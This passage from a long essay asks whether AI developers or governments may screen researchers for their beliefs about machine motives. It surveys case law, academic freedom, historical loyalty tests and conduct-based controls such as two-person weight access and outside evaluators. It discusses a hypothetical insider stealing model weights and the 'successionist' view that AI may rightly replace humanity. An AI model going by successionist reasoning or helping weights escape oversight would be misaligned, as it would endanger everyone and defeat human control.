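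Another difficulty is vagueness. A 2022 California law let the state's medical board punish doctors who gave patients misinformation about Covid-19, which the law defined partly as false information that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". One federal judge declined to block the law, but another blocked it in January 2023 because he thought doctors could not tell what the consensus was or who decided it. The legislature repealed the law later that year, before an appeals court had ruled, so the case did not settle whether other such rules are lawful. But a rule against contradicting the consensus on machine motives would be even vaguer, since surveys find AI researchers deeply divided.

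After *Chiles*, a board would almost certainly lose in court if it disciplined Abbott for telling a conference that fears of AI were overblown but left Brandt free to say the opposite. The board could still punish Abbott for falsely claiming to have tested a system.

### Private employers in the United States

None of these rulings would have helped Michael Druggan against xAI, a private company. Most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer may dismiss them at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none. The main exception is Montana, which requires a good reason once a probationary period has ended. Elsewhere, an employee is protected only by a contract that says otherwise or a statute that forbids the particular reason.

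Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating because of religion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, says a religious belief need not involve a god. It includes moral beliefs held with the strength of traditional religious views, but not political or economic philosophies. A belief can qualify regardless of its moral merit. In *Peterson v. Wilmur Communications* (2002), a federal court in Wisconsin ruled for a follower of Creativity, a white-supremacist creed, whose employer had demoted him after a newspaper wrote about him.

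Courts have disagreed about whether religious discrimination law protects secular moral convictions like Coyle's. In 2002 a California appeals court rejected a claim under state law by a vegan who had refused a vaccine grown in chicken embryos. Ten years later, a federal judge in Ohio let a hospital worker pursue a similar claim because she might hold her veganism as firmly as others hold a religion. A court might also let Coyle pursue a claim based on her concern for models, but she couldn't count on it.

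Dunne would have a harder time claiming protection under Title VII, because he describes a hope about the future rather than a faith that governs how he lives. His claim might be stronger if he joined a church such as Way of the Future, which Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded for the worship of AI. A sincere member could argue that Title VII protected him, but a colleague who had the same hopes and didn't belong to a church could not.

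Some states also protect political activity. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activity or to influence it by threatening to fire them. In 1979 the state's supreme court applied the law to gay employees who campaigned for equal rights, ruling that political activity includes promoting a cause, not just a candidate. If California law covered Druggan's job, he could argue that his posts promoted a cause. xAI could reply that he was answering a philosophical question, not asking anyone to do anything. Nobody has tested either argument. Brandt would have a better case if he lost his job for campaigning for a law to slow down AI.

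New York protects off-duty political activity but defines it narrowly, as things like running for office, campaigning and raising money. Dunne would probably be safest in Connecticut, which gives private employees much of the protection that the First Amendment gives public ones, unless their speech substantially interferes with their work or working relationships.

The law becomes stricter again if the government is behind a private company's decision. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing people for views the officials dislike. A company may ask an agency for help with vetting, as the White House's June 2026 memorandum envisages. But if an official threatened to cancel a contract unless the company dismissed its utilitarian employees, those employees could probably sue the official if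 they learned of the threat.

### The European rules

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain. Article 9 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The state may never punish someone merely for holding a belief, but it may limit how people express or act on beliefs if the limit has a legal basis and is necessary to protect things like public safety or other people's rights. Articles 10 and 11 protect expression and association on similar terms, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of these rights. Article 17 denies protection to people who use the Convention's rights to try to destroy the rights of others.

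In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights drew a line much like the one in *Keyishian*. A state school had dismissed Dorothea Vogt, a language teacher, for her work in the German Communist Party, although nobody had complained about her teaching. The court found, by ten votes to nine, that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and association.

The Convention applies directly only to states, but it requires them to give people some protection from private employers. Arthur Redfearn drove disabled passengers, most of them Asian, for a private company in Bradford. His Asian supervisor had nominated him for an award. The company dismissed him in 2004 after he won a local council seat for the British National Party, which then admitted only white members. In 2012 the European Court ruled by four votes to three that Britain should have given him a way to challenge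 a dismissal for his politics. It did not decide that the dismissal was unfair. Like Redfearn, Dunne has a good record and an opinion that many colleagues would find repellent, so a British or European court would probably at least have to hear his case.

In the European Union, the employment equality directive of 2000 forbids public and private employers to discriminate on grounds of religion or belief in hiring and dismissal. Article 4 allows an exception if a characteristic such as a belief is a genuine and determining requirement of the job and the employer's demand for it is proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice held in *L.F. v SCRL* (2022) that "belief" covers philosophical and spiritual convictions but not political ones. Member states may go further, and France also forbids discrimination over political opinions. It is unsettled whether successionism counts as a philosophical conviction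 under the directive.

European law also limits asking about people's beliefs. The General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, forbids organisations to record people's political opinions or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Consent is a doubtful exception in a job interview, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, so an employer could defend a file of Druggan's posts on X more easily than a questionnaire about machine motives.

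### Protected beliefs in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 forbids British employers, private ones included, to discriminate because of a religious or philosophical belief. The test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, claimed that it had made him redundant because of his views on climate change. He believed that people were changing the climate catastrophically and that he had a moral duty to live accordingly. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify, and set out five criteria:

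1. The person must genuinely hold the belief.
2. It must be a belief, not an opinion based on the present state of the evidence.
3. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, be compatible with human dignity and not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

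*Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) made the fifth criterion much easier to satisfy. Maya Forstater lost her work at a think tank after writing on Twitter that people cannot change their biological sex. An employment tribunal decided that her belief was not worthy of respect because it would offend transgender people and violate their dignity. The appeal tribunal disagreed, holding that a belief fails the criterion only if it is comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or violates other people's rights so gravely that it amounts to destroying those rights. Forstater later won her claim and more than £100,000.

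In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may not dismiss someone merely for expressing a protected belief that the employer or others dislike. It may penalise someone for expressing such a belief in an objectionable way, but the penalty must be proportionate. The court found that the school acted disproportionately when it dismissed Kristie Higgs over Facebook posts about sex education.

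The table gives the likely answers for three of the invented researchers if a board or employer turned them away solely for their beliefs. All entries are inferences.

| Researcher | US licensing board | US private employer | British employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott, who expects AI to be harmless | Unlawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Coyle, who thinks models have morally important desires | Unlawful | Probably lawful, unless a court sees her view as religious | Probably unlawful |
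| Dunne, who would welcome AI successors | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Uncertain |

Abbott would have trouble meeting the second criterion in Britain. She expects AI to be harmless because of the evidence she has seen, and she would presumably change her mind if the evidence changed. That is good science, but it makes her view look like an opinion rather than a belief. Brandt disagrees with her about the same facts, but he might do better. If he thinks that AI threatens humanity and that he has a moral duty to resist it, his belief closely resembles Nicholson's. British law could therefore protect an employee who fears AI but not a colleague who doesn't.

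Coyle has a useful precedent in the case of Jordi Casamitjana, an ethical vegan. In 2020 an employment tribunal accepted his veganism as a philosophical belief because it shaped most of his life, from his diet to his choice of transport. The decision doesn't bind other tribunals, and Coyle would have to show that her concern for models also goes beyond one opinion about one kind of software. Her request that the company store its old models would help her show this.

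### Is successionism worthy of respect in a democratic society?

Dunne could probably satisfy the first four criteria, but the fifth is more difficult. He means what he says, the future of humanity is a weighty subject, and his view is a value judgement that no new evidence about AI would refute. A tribunal might doubt whether a hope he mentions at dinner is serious and coherent enough, but someone like Faggella, who organises symposia on successors, could easily meet that objection.

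Dunne's lawyer would start with *Forstater*, where the tribunal set an extremely low bar for protecting a belief so that judges would not have to decide which opinions deserve respect. Dunne doesn't hate anyone or advocate violence, and he obeys every rule. Many people hold views that would end in a world without humans. Some philosophers think it wrong to have children, and some religious believers look forward to the end of the world. It would plainly be discrimination to dismiss a devout Christian for hoping that Christ will return soon. Dunne could say that he too is only describing the future he hopes for, and that the law can deal with any harmful act if someone attempts one.

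The employer's lawyer would answer that successionism conflicts with other people's fundamental rights more completely than almost any other belief. If AI replaced humanity against its will, everyone would lose all their rights, including the right to life. In *Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), the appeal tribunal denied protection to a form of English nationalism that included the forcible deportation of Muslims. A belief that everyone may rightly die seems worse. The comparison with religion is also imperfect because Dunne, unlike the Christian awaiting the Second Coming, works on the systems that he hopes will take over.

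The employer's last point is strong, but it is about Dunne's job and not about whether his belief deserves respect. That question would depend largely on how the tribunal described the belief. If Dunne hopes that people will gradually choose to have fewer children and leave the world to machines they admire, he should probably win, because nobody's rights are destroyed in that future. If he thinks that an AI would be entitled to kill people who refused to make way, he should probably lose, even if he has no intention of helping it. Druggan's posts about selfishness were closer to the second view. Dunne has never said which he means, so the tribunal would have to ask him.

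Even if Dunne won on this point, an employer might still lawfully refuse him some jobs. The Equality Act, like the directive, lets an employer require a particular belief, or the lack of one, if the work genuinely demands it and the requirement is proportionate. A developer might use that exception for the person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but it would have to explain why Dunne's record and a colleague's second signature were not enough protection. For most other jobs, it would struggle to show that the work required any opinion about the distant future.

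## Academic freedom and earlier belief tests of scientists

Academic freedom is the principle universities use to decide when a scholar may lose a job over an opinion. Many AI researchers trained at universities and some still work there, so they may well appeal to it if an employer asks what they think machines want. It would protect Abbott and Brandt well if they were professors, but it gives them very little protection at a company.

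### What academic freedom covers

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to choose their subjects, research them, publish and teach, within the standards of their discipline. The founding American text is the *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, which a committee of professors wrote for the new American Association of University Professors (AAUP). The committee's chairman had received 11 complaints of interference that year. The declaration defends freedom in research, in teaching, and in what professors say and do outside the university. It argues that trustees should have no more control over professors' conclusions than a president has over the decisions of the federal judges he appoints. Otherwise, it argues, the public could not tell an expert's findings from the opinions of whoever paid for them.

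The committee protected only conclusions that came from "competent and patient and sincere inquiry", and it wanted other scholars, not trustees, to judge which ones did. This requirement is the main difference between academic freedom and free speech. The US government may not punish someone for saying that the earth is flat, but a geology department may refuse to hire him. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, add that academic freedom covers research activities other than speech and belongs partly to universities as institutions.

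The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, negotiated with a group of colleges, turned the principle into terms of employment. After a trial period of at most seven years, a university should dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or in exceptional circumstances such as a financial crisis. If it alleges incompetence, it should hear evidence from other scholars. The AAUP later added that a university should not dismiss a professor for opinions expressed as a citizen unless those opinions clearly show unfitness for the post, and that it should consider the professor's whole record. If Dunne were a professor, his dinner remarks about AI successors would count for little against years of careful work.

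UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, adopted a recommendation on university teachers on 11 November 1997. *The Road to the 1997 UNESCO Statement on Academic Freedom* (Savage and Finn, 2017) describes it as the first international statement on their rights and duties with the UN's backing. Under it, university staff should be able to teach, research and publish "without constriction by prescribed doctrine", and to criticise the institution they work for. The recommendation does not bind governments, but Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. Article 13 reads: "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint ..." The official explanation, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13* page, allows the same limits as for freedom of expression, including limits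 for public safety.

A government or board of trustees that tested AI professors on their beliefs would violate the spirit of all four texts. It is harder to say what a professor's own colleagues may do, because the texts let them judge competence. They could reject an applicant for not knowing the field, but to reject Abbott for her conclusions, they would have to show that no competent researcher would agree with her, and the surveys suggest that many would.

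Industrial laboratories do not owe their staff academic freedom. An AI company can tell Brandt what to work on and stop him from publishing the result. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argue that academic freedom should cover anyone who does research to discover the truth, wherever they work. This has some appeal as an ethical ideal, but a company could hardly function if all its engineers chose their own projects.

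One idea from the AAUP's 1915 committee does apply to companies. The committee discussed colleges that exist to spread a particular doctrine, such as a religion or the benefits of tariffs. It took no position on whether they should exist, but thought they should not "sail under false colors" by presenting themselves as places of free inquiry. Similarly, if an AI developer hired only researchers who expected AI to be harmless and then published a study finding its model harmless, readers would need to know about its hiring policy.

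### The argument for open inquiry

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion people suppress may be true, or partly true, and that even a false one is useful because it makes people remember the reasons for the truth. Applied to a test of beliefs about machines, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone's beliefs about machine motives may be wrong, including those of most experts.
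2. People find errors mainly because someone disagrees and looks for them.
3. A belief test excludes people for disagreeing.
4. The people it excludes may be the ones who would have found the error.

Therefore, a belief test makes errors likely to last longer.

Mill meant this to cover moral opinions as well as factual ones. Jacobson (2021) argues in *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties* that Mill defended an unqualified freedom to hold and express any opinion or sentiment. This helps Coyle, because if models do have desires that matter morally, the people who build them may be doing something terrible without knowing it, and somebody has to be free to tell them so. It helps Dunne less, because although Mill's principle leaves him free to argue for AI successors, society can hear his argument without employing him to train AI.

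Mill also thought that expressing an opinion could be an offence in some circumstances. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Dunne does no harm by voicing his hopes at dinner, but if he knew what Eriksen was planning and repeated them to encourage Eriksen, he would be more like the person addressing the mob.

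In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared researchers, who correct and build on each other's work, to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. The helpers work best at one table, where each can see what the others have just added and look for the next piece. If each took a share of the pieces to a separate room, hardly any would fit together. A manager who told everyone where to look would limit the group to what one person could think of.

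As evidence, Polanyi described an attempt to coordinate British science after the Second World War. The Royal Society drew up lists of neglected subjects for universities to take up, and the universities seem to have ignored them. Nobody told Polanyi, a chemistry professor at Manchester, about a recommendation concerning chemistry. This shows that the plan had no effect, but not that it would have failed if the universities had followed it. At about the same time, the United States directed thousands of scientists to build an atomic bomb, and they succeeded.

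Polanyi deliberately left industrial and government laboratories out of his account. That omission matters here because companies do most of the work on the most advanced AI and already keep much of it secret from each other. Polanyi's argument counts against this secrecy at least as much as against screening, so a company that accepted it would have to share much more of its research as well as change how it hires.

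Polanyi believed that journals and laboratories have to exclude work that seems implausible, or cranks would overwhelm them. In 1947 the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Other physicists could not find a mistake, but they did not believe the results or try to repeat the experiments. Polanyi thought they had lost nothing by ignoring them. He admitted that scientists would sometimes suppress good work this way, but he considered the risk worth taking.

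Someone who wants to screen AI researchers could therefore quote Polanyi in support. But the physicists who ignored Rayleigh knew what to expect from a well-tested theory of atoms, and nobody has a comparable theory of what very advanced AI will want. The physicists also judged Rayleigh's experiments and did not stop him from doing more. An AI developer that followed their example would discard a bad safety test designed by Abbott but let her design another.

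### Harm, and mistakes nobody can correct

The harm done by some research may outweigh the value of the truth it finds. In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with far more force than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. He suggested that even people who want science to be free of moral control might agree that nobody should pursue this research.

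Later in the book, Kitcher makes a subtler case about research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some desirable role. He supposes that the evidence will be inconclusive, so a fair reader would give the claim a probability of about 50%. Lingering prejudice, however, would lead most people to treat it as almost certain. Accepting the claim would hurt the group, for example because governments would cut programmes that help it, while rejecting it would hardly improve the group's position. Kitcher therefore concludes that scientists ought not to do the research.

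Kitcher considers the objection that devout Victorians could have used the same reasoning against Darwin. He answers that Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone believed, so nobody was inclined to accept his theory too easily. Researchers who claim to find racial differences may contradict what their colleagues profess, but many people privately want to believe them. Successionists, who hold that machines may rightly replace humans, are more like Darwin, because most people have no secret wish to believe them. Kitcher's argument therefore gives little reason to discourage anyone from discussing their view.

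Kitcher's argument applies better to optimism about AI. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model may treat inconclusive tests as proof that the model is harmless, and everyone else would share the harm if it were wrong. Kitcher accepts that people should demand better evidence when a mistake would do more damage. So the company should want strong evidence before believing Abbott, but it need not dismiss her, since she can help collect that evidence.

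Kitcher opposes official bans even on research he thinks scientists should avoid. He believes a ban would convince people that the government was hiding an uncomfortable truth, and would let the researchers pose as heirs of Galileo. He expects withdrawing public money to have much the same effect. A rule against successionists could likewise help Sutton and Faggella, whose opinions might seem more daring, and perhaps more plausible, if people could lose their jobs for holding them.

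Other philosophers have questioned Kitcher's case against the research itself. *Two Millian Arguments* uses the philosopher Helen Longino's reading of Mill, in which open criticism exposes the assumptions behind a community's biases and so lets the community overcome them. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) finds some of Kitcher's key premises unconvincing. Longino's argument is persuasive where critics have access to the evidence and time to examine it. At an AI developer they may have neither, because the company owns the data and wants to release the model soon.

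The more serious difficulty is that Mill and Polanyi assume people will survive their mistakes. Polanyi recalled that physicists took 11 years to accept quantum theory, a delay that killed no one. If a developer wrongly trusted a system that could disempower humanity, no later critic could correct the mistake. In Polanyi's favourite example, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio in January 1945 about possible technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He told the story to show that nobody can steer science towards useful results, but it also shows that experts can fail to see a danger only months away.

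This is a strong reason not to wait for events to settle a dispute about AI, but a weak reason to exclude people from the dispute. If nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, researchers have to find it beforehand, which makes early disagreement more valuable. Discussion cannot undo an act like the one Eriksen plans, but requiring two people to approve any release of the weights guards against it, whatever those involved believe.

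Tsarapatsanis and Aletras discuss a computer system that predicted prison terms from Chinese court records. Critics doubted that the researchers should have published this work, since judges might use such a system to decide real cases. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras reply that the critics bear the burden of proof and that a merely speculative harm is not enough. This seems right for the prison-term system, because nobody had shown that China planned to use it. The same rule would be dangerous for a system that might kill everyone, since clear proof might come too late.

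Employers who want a belief test should bear the burden of proof. They are proposing to take away people's jobs, and nobody has yet linked opinions about machine motives to sabotage.

The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* describes an objection to researchers' conduct rather than their beliefs. In September 2019, four researchers asked the publisher Wiley to retract a paper on recognising the faces of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority that the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Wiley refused because the paper was about a technology and not a use of it. Critics answered that the likely use was obvious, and doubted that the Uyghur students whose photographs were used had given informed consent. Neither side's argument depended on what the paper's authors thought of China's policy.

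### Lysenko and the Soviet geneticists

One of the worst modern examples of a belief test in science comes from Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, thought plants could pass on characteristics acquired from their surroundings, and he rejected the Western concept of the gene. His promise of quick improvements in harvests appealed to Stalin. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had encouraged Lysenko early in his career but later opposed him. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

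In August 1948, at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the text. From then on biologists had to accept Lysenko's theory or risk their careers, and several geneticists renounced their views before the meeting ended. Universities stopped teaching genetics and laboratories closed. Historians often estimate that about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs, though the figure is rough. Lysenko kept his official support until Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Polanyi, writing in 1962, said that the Soviets had stopped genetics research for 25 years, a period that must include the persecution of the 1930s.

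The policy left Soviet biology far behind, and the damage lasted partly because the people best able to show that Lysenko was wrong had lost their laboratories. Lysenko also opposed the inbreeding methods that plant breeders used to produce hybrid maize, which most American maize farmers had adopted by 1950. How much food the country lost as a result is hard to estimate, because collective farming and the war also did enormous damage.

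The Lysenko affair resembles a belief test based on Abbott's or Brandt's predictions, since officials chose one answer to a scientific question and punished people for giving another. Testing researchers' views on machine motives would also give them a reason to recant without changing their minds. In other ways the comparison is unfair to people who favour screening, none of whom wants to send anyone to prison. Lysenko also rejected a theory that already had excellent evidence, whereas nobody knows whether advanced AI will seek power, so a rule favouring one answer might turn out to favour the correct one.

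Soviet biologists also had almost nowhere else to go, because the state employed them all. A few geneticists eventually found shelter in an institute run by nuclear physicists, who were too valuable for the government to upset. If one AI company refused to hire Abbott, she could apply to another. A licence would remove that protection, as would an agreement among the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

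### The California loyalty oath

In March 1949 the regents who govern the University of California decided to make employees swear that they did not believe in overthrowing the US government by force, or support any organisation that did. In June the regents changed the oath to be mainly about membership instead of belief, and employees had to swear that they were not members of the Communist Party. Many professors refused to sign either version, including some who detested communism.

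A faculty committee interviewed professors who would not sign and recommended keeping most of them. The regents voted 10 to 9 to accept this advice in July 1950, then voted 12 to 10 in August to reverse themselves and dismissed 31 professors. They had also dismissed more than a hundred other employees. Nobody had shown that any of the 31 was a Communist, and by then some regents were saying the issue was obedience. In 1952, a court ordered the university to take the professors back.

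Those dismissed included the medieval historian Ernst Kantorowicz, who had fought against Communists in the streets of Munich in 1919. The oath excluded him but would have admitted any Communist willing to lie. It also drove away people who could have stayed, such as the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who signed but left for Stanford because he disliked how the regents had behaved. He later founded one of the world's leading particle physics laboratories there.

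Of the historical tests, this one most resembles a questionnaire about machine motives. Its result depended on what people were willing to say, and it punished those who were stubborn or scrupulous. The company in the earlier hypothetical example caught some saboteurs along with 250 harmless employees, but the regents dismissed 31 professors without catching a known Communist.

A defender of screening could point out that communism had nothing to do with most of these professors' work and could not have made it dangerous, while an AI researcher's views about AI concern the thing he or she is building. That difference makes a question about machine motives less absurd than the oath, but researchers would not answer it any more honestly. Some would also refuse to answer on principle, as Kantorowicz did, and their employer would then have to decide whether to dismiss them without having learned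 anything about their opinions.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a rapid effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, and they were appalled by the number of people such a weapon could kill. President Truman went ahead anyway. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections.

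The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. Most of the charges concerned his friendships with Communists before and during the war, and a false story he had told Army security officers in 1943 about an attempt to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He had lied partly to protect a friend. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision.

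A three-man board questioned J. Robert Oppenheimer and dozens of witnesses for about four weeks in April and May 1954. It found that he was loyal and discreet with secrets, but recommended by two votes to one that he should not get his clearance back. The majority decided this partly because they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing". They thought the project would have started sooner if he had supported it enthusiastically. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed with the result by four votes to one, but said it was relying on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. His clearance was due to expire the day after the commission's decision. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own rules.

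The hearing directly affected only one man, and it is hard to measure how many other advisers became more cautious after it. It is still the closest precedent for a security screen on machine motives. Oppenheimer predicted that the design would fail, but he also made the value judgement that the weapon would be monstrous, and the board treated his lack of enthusiasm as a security problem. Brandt also combines a prediction with a wish to slow down. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence could question him in much the same way, while Dunne, who is keen for the machines to arrive, would seem an ideal employee.

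The comparison does not hold for the false story Oppenheimer told security officers. Lying to them is conduct, and a clearance board would be right to care about it today. If he had only given unwelcome advice, the case against him would have been much weaker, and much less useful to anyone who wants to defend the verdict. His critics could have responded to the advice by finding other advisers, as presidents often do. Removing his clearance also kept him from seeing evidence that might have changed his mind again, as the new hydrogen bomb design had in 1951.

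### What governments want AI researchers to study

A government can influence research by choosing which topics to support, without asking anyone about their beliefs. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, the American standards agency, had sent new terms to the companies, universities and other organisations that worked with its AI Safety Institute under cooperative research agreements. The earlier terms had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of these partners. The new terms left these out and asked partners to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." They also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

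Britain made a milder change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The two governments had different reasons, and the American terms called for more work on one kind of bias, while the British institute was dropping the subject.

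Public funders have done more than change the wording of agreements. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's university research outside medicine, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some for research on misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand within a few weeks, most of them unrelated to AI. In July the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing the risks of AI. But in the same plan the administration called for research on how AI systems work inside and how to keep them under control, which are Brandt's subjects, so it was not simply hostile to work on AI's dangers.

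In October 2025 the administration also offered nine universities preferential access to federal money if they accepted conditions, including some on their treatment of conservative ideas. MIT, one of the leading universities for AI, refused. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, replied that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone. The AAUP's committee had already warned in 1915 that universities that depended on legislatures for money might be pressured to suppress whichever opinions the authorities disliked, radical or conservative.

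None of this is a belief test. A researcher who fears AI could have signed the new NIST terms and studied ideological bias, which is a reasonable subject, since language models do show political leanings. Elected governments are also entitled to set priorities for public money. Polanyi thought it did not matter who paid for research so long as scientists judged its merit. The NIST terms are troubling by that standard because officials dropped whole subjects without saying the research was poor or finished.

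But the effect on a researcher may be similar to that of a test. People tend to study what worries them. Even if no official asked Brandt for his opinion, he would have to find another subject or another job if every funder stopped paying for work on power-seeking, while Abbott would hardly notice. Over several years, the field could end up with more people like her, which would skew later surveys of experts just as hiring by majority opinion would.

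Researchers can sometimes avoid such conditions by changing their vocabulary. In 2025 many American scientists removed words such as "diversity" from their grant applications while planning much the same work. A researcher testing whether a hiring model treats older applicants fairly could probably describe the experiment as a search for hidden bias. The new wording might save a good project, but the officials who approved it would know less about what they were funding.

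## Restricting actions and projects instead of beliefs

The main alternative to screening researchers for their views is to regulate what they do. A developer can secure its model weights, and a government can ban a dangerous project, without asking anyone's views on machine motives. Some of these rules govern behaviour inside companies that continue to build advanced AI, while others would stop the research.

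### Access and second signatures

The simplest conduct rule is to give people access only to the systems their work requires. All five invented researchers can access the weights of an unreleased model, but they probably don't all need to. Brandt, who looks for signs of power-seeking, could run his experiments on a secure server that doesn't let him copy the weights, and so could Abbott, Coyle and Dunne. The same limit would take away Eriksen's opportunity to smuggle the model out, even if nobody suspected him. But it slows everyone's work, including the safety work.

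Somebody still has to handle the weights, so a developer can also require a second person's approval. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its weights required authorisation from two people. It had also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft.

Suppose the second person is a random colleague at the invented company described earlier, which has 5 saboteurs among its 5,000 staff. Eriksen's chance of getting another saboteur is 4 in 4,999, or about 1 in 1,250. Carelessness is a bigger problem. If one colleague in ten approves requests without reading them, Eriksen has a 1 in 10 chance of success. Abbott, who thinks most safety tests are a waste of time, might be one of those careless colleagues. Her manager could find out by sending her a few bogus requests and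 seeing whether she refuses them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their methods for protecting unreleased weights, including from their own staff. The act lets developers choose the methods, and no American law is known to require that these include approval by a second person.

### Outside evaluators

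Managers can ignore their own company's rules, so it helps to have an on-site inspector whose promotion doesn't depend on them. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI developers have also begun to admit outside evaluators, but the companies negotiate the terms, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo shows how much a company can control whom evaluators talk to.

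In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included independent evaluators in his proposed principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Burnham, the British prime minister, wants independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks, and hopes other countries will agree to this at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. A US Senate bill, S. 2938, would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI, with outside assessments where feasible and fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial legislation tracker.

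An evaluator could repeat Abbott's tests and find what they missed. Brandt would have someone to talk to outside his chain of command, and Coyle could ask for an independent review of her evidence about models' desires. The evaluator would have no reason to notice Dunne, who does nothing wrong, and would notice Eriksen only by checking access requests.

### Protection for people who report dangers

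Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's 2026 law now forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Brandt and Abbott would qualify, but an accountant who came across the same evidence probably would not. The law protects reports to officials and superiors, but not to an independent evaluator such as METR.

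Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is broader in one way, because it protects workers in any job who report a danger to people's health or safety. An American bill, S. 1792, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations to supervisors, regulators or Congress, according to Congress Docket. They could complain to the Labor Department if their employer retaliated. A discussion draft posted by Rep. Trahan's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also includes whistleblower provisions. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection could win large majorities in both parties.

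These laws don't depend on the employee's general opinion of AI. Brandt would use them most, because he expects danger and looks for it, but Dunne could use them too if he saw a manager falsify a test. Colleagues who knew they were protected might also report Eriksen if he let something slip.

### Disclosing commitments

American scientists with federal health grants must tell their universities about financial interests that might affect their research. An AI developer could go further and require employees to declare any commitment that bears on their role, such as payments from a competitor, a job offer from a foreign government, membership in a group that wants to free AI models, or a promise made to a model.

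Unlike a belief, a commitment usually leaves evidence that an investigator can check. Under a disclosure rule, Coyle would have nothing to declare, because she has promised the models nothing. Dunne would have to declare any seat on the board of a successionist foundation, but not hopes for AI successors. Brandt would have to declare any seat on the board of a campaign for slower development. If Eriksen had a buyer, he would lie about it, but the company could dismiss him for the lie as soon as it found the payment, perhaps before he had copied anything. If he is acting alone out of pity for the model, the rule would not catch him.

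No known law requires AI staff to disclose commitments of this kind, and companies' conflict-of-interest policies mostly concern money and outside jobs. The attention to money is justified, because if Abbott owns shares that will rise when the model goes on sale, they may influence how she reads an ambiguous test more than any theory about machine motives would.

### Releasing a system on purpose

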